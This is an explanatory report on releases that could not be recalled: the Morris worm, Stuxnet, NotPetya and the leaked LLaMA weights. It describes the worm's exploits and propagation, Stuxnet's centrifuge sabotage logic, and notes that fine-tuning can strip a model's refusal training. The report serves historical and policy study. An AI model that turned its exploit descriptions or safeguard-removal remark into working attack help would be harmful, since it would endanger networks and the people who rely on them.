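# Software that could not be recalled: the Morris worm, Stuxnet, NotPetya and the leaked LLaMA weights

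## What recall means for software and model weights

In a software recall, the maker or someone acting for the maker withdraws or disables every copy of a released program or file. Companies can come close to this with programs that depend on their servers. No recall took place in four well-known cases. The Morris worm, which a Cornell University graduate student released in November 1988, copied itself onto thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. Stuxnet, active from about 2009, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and turned up on computers in many other countries. NotPetya went out in June 2017 through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and made data unrecoverable at companies around the world. In March 2023 somebody posted a public download link for LLaMA, a language model whose files Meta had been sending to approved researchers. Each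 case raises the questions of why nobody could recall the copies and what limited the harm.

### Worms, viruses and weights

A host is a computer attached to a network. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to gain access or control, and a patch is a change to the flawed software that fixes the flaw. The payload of a malicious program is the part that does the intended damage, not the part that spreads the program. *Definitions and Basic Concepts*, a page from an older guide to computer viruses, describes the payload as optional, and the Morris worm had none. The worm did harm by running so many copies of itself on hosts that they slowed to a halt.

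The word "worm" was in dispute in 1988. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a worm as a program that can run independently and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when one of them runs. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University and one of the people who took the 1988 program apart, traces the name to the tapeworms in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory borrowed it for programs that moved around a network doing useful work, so some people in 1988 thought of worms as harmless and wanted a nastier word for this one. Spafford objected that intent and effect are hard to judge, and that the method of spreading is a better basis for a name.

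Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, who analysed the same program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), preferred "virus". In *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), they ask what corresponds to the cell that a biological virus infects. They reject the network, because the program attacked particular computers on it, and the programs stored on those computers, because it modified none of them. They think running processes fit best, because the code came in through a background process and tricked it into creating a new process, which then tried to reproduce. Spafford replied that computer professionals should not need an advanced degree in biology to use their own vocabulary. He also describes the MIT argument as treating the whole Internet as the infected host, a reading that the February 1989 version of the MIT paper considers and rejects. Later usage follows Spafford. The *virus*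 entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a program that spreads by modifying other programs, and IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes a worm as needing no such carrier.

The argument over names matters in practice because recalling every copy requires knowing what a copy is and where to find it. A virus is stored inside other programs' files, while the Morris worm deleted its own files from the disk once it had started and kept running as a process.

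Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can adapt a model to a new language or to medical notes, and it can also remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Unlike a worm, a weights file does not spread by itself. A person has to make each copy, and the copy does nothing until a person loads it. This changes which defences can work, because a patch can shut a worm out of a computer but cannot stop someone from keeping a file.

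### Recall and clean-up

Suppose a company sells thermostats that contact its server every night and install whatever update they find there. If an update turns out to be faulty, the company can replace it, and by the next morning nearly every thermostat in use will run a corrected version, whether or not the householder has noticed. This is a recall, or close to one. Now suppose the company puts an internal design file on its website by mistake, and a few hundred strangers download it before anyone notices. The company can delete its own copy and write to any of the strangers it can identify, but it cannot see their disks or delete anything from them.

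In a clean-up, by contrast, the owners of the affected machines remove the copies and close the flaw themselves, without the maker's help. Most defence against malicious software works this way, so NIST's guide to malware incidents is written for the organisations that own the machines. Clean-up also ended the Morris worm. People at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere worked out how it got in and published patches, which each site then had to apply to its own hosts. Spafford found no mechanism in the worm's code that would have halted its spread.

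A thorough clean-up can resemble a recall, but it is slower and depends on many separate decisions. Most machines were back on the Internet within a week of the Morris worm's release, but network monitors still recorded infection attempts in early December, a month after the release.

European law uses the word more loosely. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, so a failed attempt still counts. The definition covers only systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a model on a home computer. The Act uses a separate word, withdrawal, for measures that aim to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching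 the market. A company that takes down a download link is doing something closer to withdrawal, because it stops supply from one source and leaves existing copies where they are.

### What a recall needs

The thermostat company's recall works because the company knows where its devices are, can reach them, and built them to carry out its commands. If any of these is missing, the recall fails or the company can only ask the devices' owners to cooperate.

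A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer keep track of the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe how they use, adapt or redistribute the model. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes its own weights, so the concession comes partly from a developer with a stake in open release. Researchers have proposed partial remedies, including watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that tie a modified model to its original. Tse and colleagues judge both harder to sustain in an open model than in one that users reach through a company's servers. A fingerprint also helps only after somebody has found the copy, and a search for exact duplicates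 would miss a copy that someone had republished after removing its safeguards.

A recall also needs a channel to the copies already released, and a downloaded model runs without any connection to its developer. A closed model stays on the company's own machines, so the company can change what every user gets at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with about a hundred contributors, names this as a main difference between closed and downloadable models. The author of a worm can build in a channel before release by adding a kill switch, a condition such as a date or a network signal that makes running copies stop spreading or acting. An ordinary file of weights has no place for a kill switch, because it holds numbers and the software that reads them belongs to the user. Some researchers are working on encrypted weights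 that run only after an authorised decryption step, but according to Tse and colleagues nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of the largest models.

A kill switch can stop copies of a program without the cooperation of the people who hold them. Without one, the maker has to rely on those people, and an improved version of an open-weight model replaces the old one only where users choose to install it. Hosting sites can help by removing a model from public view. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to anyone motivated, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The holders with the worst intentions are the least likely to delete their copies when asked.

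All of this assumes that the maker wants the copies back. NotPetya's makers built it to destroy data, so it is not surprising that they didn't recall it. The useful questions are whether they could have stopped it if they had changed their minds, and what did stop it.

The definition includes the word "every" because a single remaining copy of a worm or a file can restore the whole population. One infected host can start the spread again wherever unpatched hosts remain, and one person with a file can post it for everybody. If a company recalls a thermostat and misses one in a thousand, the problem stays that size, but a recall that reaches 99.9 per cent of the copies of a worm or a file may achieve very little.

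### Copies that last and damage that lasts

After software or model weights are released, it may be impossible to delete every copy, to undo the damage the copies do, or both, and the two problems are easy to confuse.

A worm can die out once owners have patched or disconnected every host it could infect, and still leave disks whose contents nobody can restore. NotPetya posed this danger because it was a wiper, malicious software that makes data unrecoverable. Model weights can remain on thousands of disks for decades and have very little effect, perhaps because better models are free to download or because the weights never gave anyone an ability they lacked.

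That second possibility is usually called marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. However, marginal risk is unlikely to stay fixed.

The added risk from releasing model weights can rise or fall. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases across successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each looks acceptable by itself. People can also fine-tune a model after release, so a judgement made on release day may miss what they later get it to do.

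As far as anyone could tell, the Morris worm's running copies had died out by the end of 1988, but its code survived. Teams at MIT and Berkeley had captured it and reconstructed readable source code by 4 November. Eichin and Rochlis explain that both teams wanted to protect the reconstruction because someone could modify it and release a damaging version before enough sites had fixed the flaws. The teams did not expect to keep the underlying knowledge secret. Nobody ever collected the stored copies, and patches did more than secrecy could to make them harmless. A worm's danger therefore depends on how many copies are running and how many hosts are still vulnerable, whereas any stored copy of model weights works as well as the original once somebody loads it.

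### Kinds of evidence

Much of what people know about the three malicious programs comes from decompiled code, which analysts produce by turning a captured program's machine instructions back into something a person can read. Decompiled code is good evidence of what a program could do but poor evidence of why someone wrote it, and it does not always explain what happened. By the morning of 4 November, the MIT team knew that the Morris worm destroyed nothing, but they had no idea why it had spread so fast. Logs and messages supply times and places. Spafford assembled his chronology largely from personal mail, mailing lists and postings to Usenet, an early discussion network, and he warns that drifting clocks and crashed machines make some of the times inexact.

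Court and company records add sworn testimony and accounts of money lost, but they also reflect the interests of the people who produced them. The US statute that Spafford singled out as a possible basis for prosecuting the Morris worm's author required a loss of at least $1,000 within a year. Such a rule gives prosecutors a reason to count costs generously and the defence a reason to dispute them. Damage estimates in the press have no opposing side to dispute them, and they are usually a guessed number of machines multiplied by a guessed cost for each.

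Models and measurements of spread can explain why a worm slows down if researchers know how many hosts were susceptible to it. The figure of 60,000 for the Internet of 1988 counts every computer, but the Morris worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX machines running versions of Berkeley UNIX. Dividing the number of infected hosts by 60,000 therefore understates the share of susceptible hosts it infected.

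Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and measure the result. Tse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. Questioning a model as released shows only the least that a determined person could get out of it, while fine-tuning or editing the weights first gives a better idea of the most they could get. Neither kind of test measures how many people have tried, or what happened when they did.

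### The trouble with four famous cases

The four cases are famous because they went badly, or looked as if they would, and they are well documented because many people had reason to investigate them. A program that its maker stopped within the hour, or a worm that died out after reaching a dozen hosts, seldom leaves behind a court file or a decompilation. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often releases escape their makers or what share of those escapes do serious harm.

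These cases are better evidence of what can happen and how it came about. If a worm spread for a month with no kill switch, then that is possible, and the code and logs often show the steps. Claims about what limited the harm need more evidence. For example, the claim that prompt patching saved the Internet in 1988 depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. Releases that somebody managed to stop provide a partial comparison, though the ones that become publicly known may not be typical either.

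Three of the four cases are programs that copy themselves, while the fourth is a file that people copy, so whatever the first three have in common may not apply to it. There is also little public record on weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which means they did not count the LLaMA leak as a theft. Their count would also leave out any theft that nobody detected or that a company kept secret.

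## The Morris worm, 1988

In 1988 the Internet was mainly a tool for researchers in the United States, who used it mostly for electronic mail. GAO (1989), the investigative office of the US Congress, reported that it joined more than 500 separate networks and over 60,000 hosts, up from about 200 listed hosts in 1982. Each network had its own operations centre, and no organisation ran the whole. The universities and laboratories that owned the hosts were responsible for security, and their systems managers were typically researchers doing the job part-time. Managers who noticed something wrong on the night of 2 November often did not know whom to tell.

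Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wanted to show how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. Cornell's mail logs contain what look like tests of one of his attacks from 19 October onwards. They also show a launch at 5:02 p.m. on 2 November, and the worm reaching a second Cornell machine two minutes later. The court found that he released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. By midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, the University of Maryland and an Army research laboratory.

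### One infection, step by step

A copy of the worm on one host had four ways into another. The first was a flaw in sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most Berkeley UNIX systems. Its testing mode let a sender supply a set of commands in place of a recipient's address, and many suppliers and administrators left that mode switched on.

The second was the finger service, which gave remote users public details about the people with accounts on a host. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked whether the request would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the address where the program was to continue, so the finger service ran instructions that the worm had placed in the request. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

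The other two ways in needed no programming error. Users could list "trusted" hosts, from which they could log in without a password, and the worm read those lists and tried to get into the hosts on them. It also guessed passwords. UNIX kept everyone's encrypted password in a file that any user could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare the results without leaving failed logins in the security logs. It tried the account name, that name backwards and a few other obvious choices, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the host's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Once it had a password, it tried other machines where the same person had an account.

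Each route let the attacking copy run commands on the new host. The copy used this access to send 99 lines of source code for a small program, the bootstrap, which the new host compiled. The bootstrap connected back to the attacking copy and identified itself with a number the copy had just issued. It then fetched three files: the main program compiled for a Sun 3, the main program compiled for a VAX, and the bootstrap's source for use in the next infection. The worm tried both versions of the main program without checking which kind of machine it was on. Whichever version ran read all the files into memory and deleted them from the disk. Spafford points out that the bootstrap had room for 20 files, which led to speculation that Morris had planned a larger version.

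The new copy then looked for other hosts to attack. It began with gateways, the machines that connect one network to another, and then tried hosts named in trust lists and mail-forwarding files. After each success it went back to guessing passwords for a while. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a fresh process that had a new identification number and the name of an ordinary command interpreter, so a manager looking at a list of running programs would see nothing odd. The code also included routines for attacking hosts at guessed addresses. Eichin and Rochlis ran a captured copy on workstations at MIT behind a filter, never saw it attack a guessed address, and concluded that those routines probably did not work.

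### The one-in-seven rule

Morris did not want several copies on one host, because they would slow it down and attract attention, so he gave the worm an infection marker, a way to detect that a host already had a copy. A running copy listened for connections from other copies on the same host. When a new copy connected, the two used random numbers to pick one of them, which was supposed to quit.

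According to the appeals court, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and did not install another if the computer reported that it did. Morris worried that programmers would defeat the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. He underestimated how often other copies of the worm would check the same computer.

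Spafford worked from the decompiled code and places the one-in-seven rule at a different step. One copy in seven never checked for other copies, so it could not lose a coin toss and became "immortal". He thinks this was probably the main reason that hosts filled up with copies.

The two versions predict much the same long-run result. If seven new copies reach a host one after another, and the host already has one listening copy, about one extra copy stays permanently. In the court's version, the other six never got onto the host, but in the code they were already running when they checked for another copy, and each had already tried to infect another machine. The marker could therefore only remove some of the copies that had already arrived.

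A losing copy was slow to quit. Eichin and Rochlis found that it set a flag to quit, which took effect only after the copy had gathered its lists of hosts and users, tried all the obvious passwords, and tried ten words from its own dictionary. Donn Seeley of the University of Utah, who analysed the worm with the Berkeley team, calculates in *A Tour of the Worm* that a losing copy would keep running for more than 15 minutes and attack at least eight hosts in that time.

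Eichin and Rochlis also found timing faults that raised the share of immortal copies above one in seven. If several copies reached a clean host within a few seconds of each other, none found a listener and all tried to become the listener. One succeeded, and the rest gave up but kept running, and no later check could stop them. A heavily loaded host could also be too slow to finish the exchange of numbers, and a new copy that got no proper reply kept running. Each extra copy slowed the host further and made the next check more likely to fail.

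Judging by the logs, the one-in-seven rule alone does not seem enough to explain how quickly machines became overloaded. A physics department machine at the University of Chicago recorded over 225 attacks from Cornell in seven and a half hours. If all had succeeded, the rule alone would have left about 32 permanent copies by morning. The main computer science machine at Utah reached its limit of 100 active processes 77 minutes after it was first infected. The comparison is rough, because the two machines were attacked at different rates and some of the 100 processes were probably compilers working on new copies, but it supports Seeley's view that several faults combined.

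They all result from a design that made the worm harder to kill but easier to notice. Seeley thought the weak population control might even have been a deliberate compromise between fast spread and late discovery. The trial record, which he did not have, suggests it was a miscalculation.

### Why Morris could not call it back

By the court's account, Morris soon saw that the worm was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected. He had no way to stop it, because he did not know where the copies were and had written them to be hard to kill. They hid under an ordinary name and scrambled their text to slow down analysis. They also tested other copies with "magic numbers", so that an administrator could not easily pass off an impostor as a real copy. Some people suggested defeating the worm by setting its quit flag from outside, through the system's shared program libraries. This did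 almost nothing, because the worm still had work to finish before it acted on the flag, and a neighbouring host soon replaced any copy that quit.

Part of the code looks like the beginning of a reporting system. About one copy in fifteen tried to send a single byte to one machine at Berkeley. Whoever controlled that machine could have read the sender's address from each message and built a partial map of the infection. But the code set up one kind of network connection and then tried to send a message of another kind, so no byte was sent. The MIT team thought for a while that they could see these messages and replies to them, until a colleague searched his recordings of network traffic and found none. Nobody at Berkeley found a program set up to receive the messages, and Spafford and Seeley both raise the possibility that Morris meant them only to throw suspicion on Berkeley.

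Even if the worm's reporting code had worked, Morris could not have recalled it. He would have learned where some of the copies were, but he could not have sent them instructions, and the worm had no code for carrying them out. Like anyone else who understood the worm, he could only ask the owners of the infected machines to act.

### The warning

Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list read by network specialists. It warned that there might be a virus loose on the Internet and gave three ways to guard against it: rebuild sendmail without the testing mode, fix the finger service or turn it off, and turn off a service that ran commands for remote users who supplied a password. Sudduth later said he left his name off because he did not want to answer questions about how he knew.

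He sent it by connecting from a Harvard terminal directly to the mail program of a machine at Brown University. Each machine that handled the message stamped it with a time, and Eichin and Rochlis printed the stamps. Here they are in Eastern time:

| Received | By | Time since previous stamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 November, 3:34 a.m. | First machine at Brown | |
| 3 November, 3:47 a.m. | Second machine at Brown | 13 minutes |
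| 3 November, 3:47 a.m. | A major mail-forwarding machine | Under a minute |
| 5 November, 2:23 a.m. | SRI International, which hosted the mailing list | 46 hours 36 minutes |
| 5 November, 5:59 a.m. | MIT | 3 hours 36 minutes |

The message took a little over 50 hours to get from Harvard to MIT. Eichin and Rochlis give a delay of 20 hours at the forwarding machine and another 6 before MIT received it, which are the figures you get if you subtract the clock times and ignore the dates and time zones. Seeley's "almost two days" fits the timestamps, and Spafford's "well over 24 hours" is compatible with them.

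The message got stuck at the forwarding machine because its operators had disconnected the machine from the network to protect it from the worm. Many sites did something similar. At 3:10 that morning, the MIT Media Lab posted a notice that it would neither accept nor deliver outside mail until someone had found a cure and could announce it by some means other than email. Eichin and Rochlis call the mail shutdowns a serious mistake. The worm could still infect a host by other routes, and sites that received their mail through that host got no news by email. Spafford forwarded a warning and a fix from Purdue at 8:18 a.m., but his message did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

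Completely disconnecting a site from the network stopped the worm there. Eichin and Rochlis list this among the most effective defences, and it needed no expertise. But it also caused problems for people elsewhere, because a disconnected site could not report what it had learned or pass on their mail. MIT and Berkeley both stayed connected throughout and did most of the work of taking the program apart.

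When the warning was sent at 3:34 a.m., the worm had been running for more than ten hours. According to GAO, it had infected thousands of machines by early morning, and prompt delivery would have come too late for most of them. But the warning might still have helped, because it described the finger flaw, which nobody else is known to have identified by then. The first public description of the flaw to reach people came from the University of Rochester at about 7:20 that evening, nearly 16 hours later. In the meantime, the worm kept getting into VAX machines whose managers had fixed sendmail and thought they were safe.

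### What limited the harm

The worm read no private mail and planted nothing for later use, and its main harm was lost computing and staff time. GAO reported the opinion of computer experts that "a few changes" could have produced widespread damage, and that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them. GAO did not name the experts or describe the changes, so this section considers, for each factor that limited the harm, whether a few changes would have removed it.

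The worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with Berkeley UNIX. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that most machines on the network were therefore never in danger, and they take this as an argument for variety among machines. At the University of Pennsylvania the worm made 210 attempts in 12 hours and found no susceptible machine. Spafford's 2003 paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites estimates that it affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the Internet, though the higher number began as a guess about MIT. The finger attack worked only on VAXes, but Spafford judged that a Sun version would have taken a matter of hours to write. Extending the worm to other types of machine would have been harder, because each needed its own compiled program.

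**No destructive payload.** The experts' opinion is strongest on this point. The MIT and Berkeley teams kept the reconstructed source code private because adding a destructive line or two to it would have taken far less skill than writing a new worm. However, a destructive line would normally have had only the powers of the account the worm was running under, and the worm almost never gained a system administrator's powers. It could have deleted the files of users whose passwords it had guessed, but on many hosts it would have had trouble wrecking the whole system. Seeley thought this protection was partly luck, since several flaws that became known in the following weeks would have let the worm destroy a system thoroughly.

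Because the worm lived in memory, switching a computer off killed every copy on it. The court records that Morris intended this, and that computers of the time typically shut down every week or two. He expected the shutdowns to keep copies from piling up. They gave little relief on 3 November, because neighbouring hosts still had copies. At Utah, Jeff Forys killed all the worms on the main machine at 1:20 a.m. Eastern time, but within about 20 minutes its load was higher than before. He shut the machine down, and half an hour later the load was worse again. Shutting down worked once a site had blocked the worm's ways in or disconnected from the network, because no infected file was left on the disk to start the worm again. A version that restarted with the computer would have been much harder to clear, though without an administrator's powers it would have had few places to hide the instruction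 to restart.

The fault that overloaded computers also revealed the worm. Princeton's main machine crashed soon after infection, and managers elsewhere found their computers too slow to log in to. People misread the overload at first. Staff at the Media Lab took the worm for a runaway program of their own, killed it and went out for dinner. Spafford found his machines overloaded at 7:30 a.m., suspected a hardware problem he had seen before, and asked for a restart.

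Eichin and Rochlis regard the reinfection faults as critical to the worm's failure, since they caused people to notice it and fight back. This supports GAO's second scenario. Had the marker worked as Morris intended, each host would have carried one or two quiet copies, and the worm might have run for much longer before anyone looked for it. Its probes would still have left odd messages in many logs, but the Media Lab's logs held scattered messages of the same kind from before the attack, and nobody had looked into them. A quiet worm would have done very little harm, however, unless it also carried a harmful payload.

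On Thursday afternoon, staff at Purdue noticed that the worm assembled itself in a shared scratch area under the name "sh". It chose another name if a file called "sh" already existed, but its check ignored directories. If an administrator created an empty directory called "sh", the worm tried to write its program there and failed. Spafford's group tested this defence repeatedly and published it at about 9:20 p.m. It required no source code, took a moment to set up and did not disrupt users, although the attacked machine still wasted time compiling. It was also the most fragile of the defences, since Morris could have defeated it by changing one name.

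Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted the first fix for sendmail just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, about 13 hours after the release. He also suggested renaming the compiler and linker, which the worm needed to build itself on each new host. This was a better defence than the patch because it protected against every route in, including flaws that nobody had found yet. The patch alone was not enough, and Purdue staff posted a warning at 2:50 p.m. after seeing patched machines become infected again. Spafford notes, with some irritation, that people at Berkeley and MIT had known this for over 12 hours without publicising it.

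A Berkeley researcher worked out the finger attack at about 8 a.m. and mailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for 12 hours. Bostic's fix for it came out at 10:18 p.m. (Spafford's chronology has 7:19, which looks like the Pacific time.)

The patches came quickly by ordinary standards and ended the outbreak, but they came too late to limit its spread on the first night. If the worm had erased files on arrival, thousands of machines would have lost them before Bostic sent his first message. Some sites also lacked the skill or the means to apply the fixes. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no UNIX expert on site and received conflicting advice. Most commercial customers did not have the source code and had to wait for their suppliers, and more than a month later several suppliers had reportedly still not issued patches for the two flaws. One supplier told GAO that it had to prepare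 about 12 patches for a single fix, to cover its various machines and versions of UNIX.

Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, says the cleanup took 48 to 72 hours and credits university computer scientists, adding that government and commercial organisations were slower to respond. Some sites stayed off the network for more than three weeks because they doubted its security.

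The evidence supports GAO's experts on destruction and concealment, which both depended on choices or mistakes in Morris's code. It supports them less well on reach, because the variety of machines on the network would have protected most hosts from any version he could have produced quickly. The same defenders would have faced a more destructive worm, but the backups sites had already made would have mattered more than anything the defenders did that day.

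### CERT and the conviction

On 8 November about 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center to review what had happened. They concluded that informal contacts among UNIX specialists had stopped the worm and that formal systems had played little part, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency acted only after an intruder, at the end of the month, used a known flaw in a file-transfer program to break into a machine on the military's network. It then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to emergencies on two of the Internet's largest networks. CERT had no authority over the other networks, and in June 1989 GAO was still asking for a body to take charge of security across the whole Internet.

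Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year. A federal jury then convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which GAO had described as untried against programs of this kind. The Act punished anyone who "intentionally" gained access to certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. Morris's main argument on appeal was that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had stated the required mental state for both the access and the damage, and Congress had kept it only for the access when it rewrote the provision.

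Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was entitled to send mail across the network. The judges answered that he had used the mail and finger programs to break in rather than for their intended purpose, and that he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account. The court therefore held him responsible for an overload that he had made a poor attempt to prevent. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

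## Stuxnet and its spread beyond Natanz

The enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran, spins uranium gas at supersonic speed in thousands of centrifuges, connected in groups of 164 called cascades. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the motors and valves. Engineers write the controllers' instructions on ordinary Windows computers, using a Siemens program called Step 7, and load them over a cable. The plant had no connection to the Internet, so an outsider who wanted to change those instructions needed to get a program onto a laptop or USB stick that somebody would carry in.

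Stuxnet's makers designed it to travel this way. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, describes it as a joint American and Israeli project that began under President Bush. Sanger, a New York Times reporter, relied on anonymous officials, and the companies that analyzed the code reached no conclusion about who wrote it. The makers had several controls that Morris lacked, including servers that could send instructions to the copies, a routine for removing them and a stop date, but the worm still turned up in more than 155 countries.

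### A payload for one plant

Stuxnet's spreading code could run on almost any 32-bit Windows computer of the time, but its payload was much more selective. Symantec, an American antivirus company, traced how the payload worked in the fullest published analysis of the code, last revised in February 2011.

On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the file that Step 7 uses to exchange instructions with a controller. Every 15 minutes it looked for a particular model of controller and counted the attached frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. It infected the controller only if it found at least 33 converters from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and the other in Finland.

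The code then waited while the motors ran normally. It counted readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz, up to 60 a minute, on a counter that started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, which took almost 13 days at that rate. It then raised the converters' maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes before letting normal operation resume. The counter restarted from zero, so the next attack came about 27 days later. In that attack, the code cut the frequency to 2 hertz and then raised it to 1,064. The two kinds of attack alternated from then on. During each one, Stuxnet fed recorded normal readings to the operators' screens and blocked a routine that might have shut the equipment down safely.

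*Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an older version with a different attack, which closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the cascades. This version also checked its target even more narrowly. Before acting, it read the labels that engineers had given to valves and gauges. The labels had to name a module between A21 and A28, which matches the names used at Natanz, and their numbering had to fit cascades of up to 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. It then attacked the six cascades that fitted best.

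These labels are the best evidence in the code that Natanz was the target. When Symantec first announced its findings, in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), it did not know what equipment the controllers were running. The instructions only set a numbered address to some value, and the address could have belonged to a pump or a conveyor belt. Symantec asked anyone who had programmed large industrial systems for help.

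Later versions of Stuxnet contained an unfinished copy of the valve attack, aimed at a different Siemens controller. According to Symantec's step-by-step account, when an engineer updated one of these controllers, Stuxnet wrote its blocks of code there without checking for a particular layout. The blocks never ran because a necessary function was missing. But if the controller already had a data block numbered 8061, Stuxnet could change three bytes in it and disturb whatever the controller was running. Symantec describes this as a risk in the code and reports no case of it.

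### From project files to Windows flaws

| | Version 0.5 | Versions 1.x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest traces | Server registration in November 2005; a copy submitted to a scanning service in November 2007 | Builds dated June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010 |
| Ways of spreading | Step 7 project files | Project files, USB sticks, shared network folders, two flaws in Windows network services, and a fixed password in Siemens database software |
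| Attack | Closes valves | Changes motor speeds |
| Stop date for new infections | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 |

Stuxnet 0.5 infected the files in which engineers store their controller projects, including any it found on a USB stick. Opening an infected project in Siemens's Step 7 software ran the worm. It therefore spread mostly among people who exchanged these files, though they could also pass it on by email.

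The 1.x versions could spread between computers that had no Siemens software. The March 2010 build exploited an unpatched flaw in the way Windows displayed shortcut files, so a user could run the worm just by viewing the contents of an infected USB stick. McDonald and colleagues think the more aggressive spreading methods, together with the new attack, suggest that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its makers' goals. These methods also infected many more unrelated computers, which Symantec thinks the attackers may have accepted in order to reach a computer that was never online.

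### What the infection logs show

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the computer's name, its network domain and the time to a log inside the new copy. A single recovered copy therefore lists every computer on its route, back to the first. Symantec noticed the timestamps in November 2010 but found them "largely useless" until it had enough copies, according to its blog post quoted in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. By February 2011 it had 3,280 copies, which recorded about 12,000 infections. All of them led back to ten first infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

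Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) named the organisations, which Symantec had left unnamed. The Russian antivirus company had analysed more than 2,000 of its own copies of the worm. The dates below are Symantec's.

| Organisation identified by Kaspersky | First infections |
| --- | --- |
| Foolad Technic, an industrial automation company in Isfahan | 23 June 2009 and 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh, an industrial automation company in Isfahan | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010 and 13 May 2010 |
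| Neda Industrial Group | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed, an industrial automation company | 19 July 2009 (Kaspersky gives 7 July) |
| Probably Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge developer | Three computers on 11 May 2010 |

The attackers released Stuxnet in three waves, each with a different build. The March 2010 wave began at a single company, Behpajooh, but accounts for 69 per cent of the traced infections. The April build was almost identical and reached the same company in May, but it hardly spread from there. The difference probably had more to do with where the worm arrived than with its code. Kaspersky found that on 24 April a copy passed from Behpajooh to what was probably Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had connections to dozens of other businesses. By July the worm had spread from there to companies in Russia and Belarus.

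The total number of infections comes from a different source, the reports that infected computers sent to the makers' servers if they could get online. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010 and by 29 September had counted approximately 100,000 infected hosts, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. The count omits computers that were never online. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers, so the Iranian share is likely to be too low. Symantec had traced only the 12,000 infections back to ten machines, although Dark Reading wrote that all of the more than 100,000 led back to them.

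A log can show the order in which a copy moved between computers, but only for branches from which somebody recovered a copy. Symantec had very few copies of the June 2009 build, and newer versions may have replaced many copies of that build. Symantec's map of infections consists mostly of long single lines, as if each computer had infected only one other, and the company thinks missing samples are the main reason.

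The logs are also weak evidence of how the first copies arrived. The June 2009 build infected Foolad Technic about 12 hours after its makers compiled it, and Kaspersky argues that this almost rules out a USB stick. But Symantec warns that time zones and badly set clocks could make any of the recorded times wrong, and such errors matter most for a gap as short as 12 hours. Symantec thinks somebody used one USB stick on all three computers at the fifth organisation, which would mean moving it between two of them in 17 seconds.

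### The dispute over the escape

According to Sanger, in the summer of 2010 a programming error let a new version of the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left Natanz and went online, the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed and began copying itself around the world. Sanger's sources were people who described the briefing at which President Obama heard the news. One of the briefers said they thought the Israelis had modified the code, and Vice President Biden blamed Israel. Sanger says it is unclear who introduced the error.

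This is good evidence of what officials told the president but weaker evidence of what had happened, because the briefers were unsure and spoke within days of the discovery, months before Symantec interpreted the logs.

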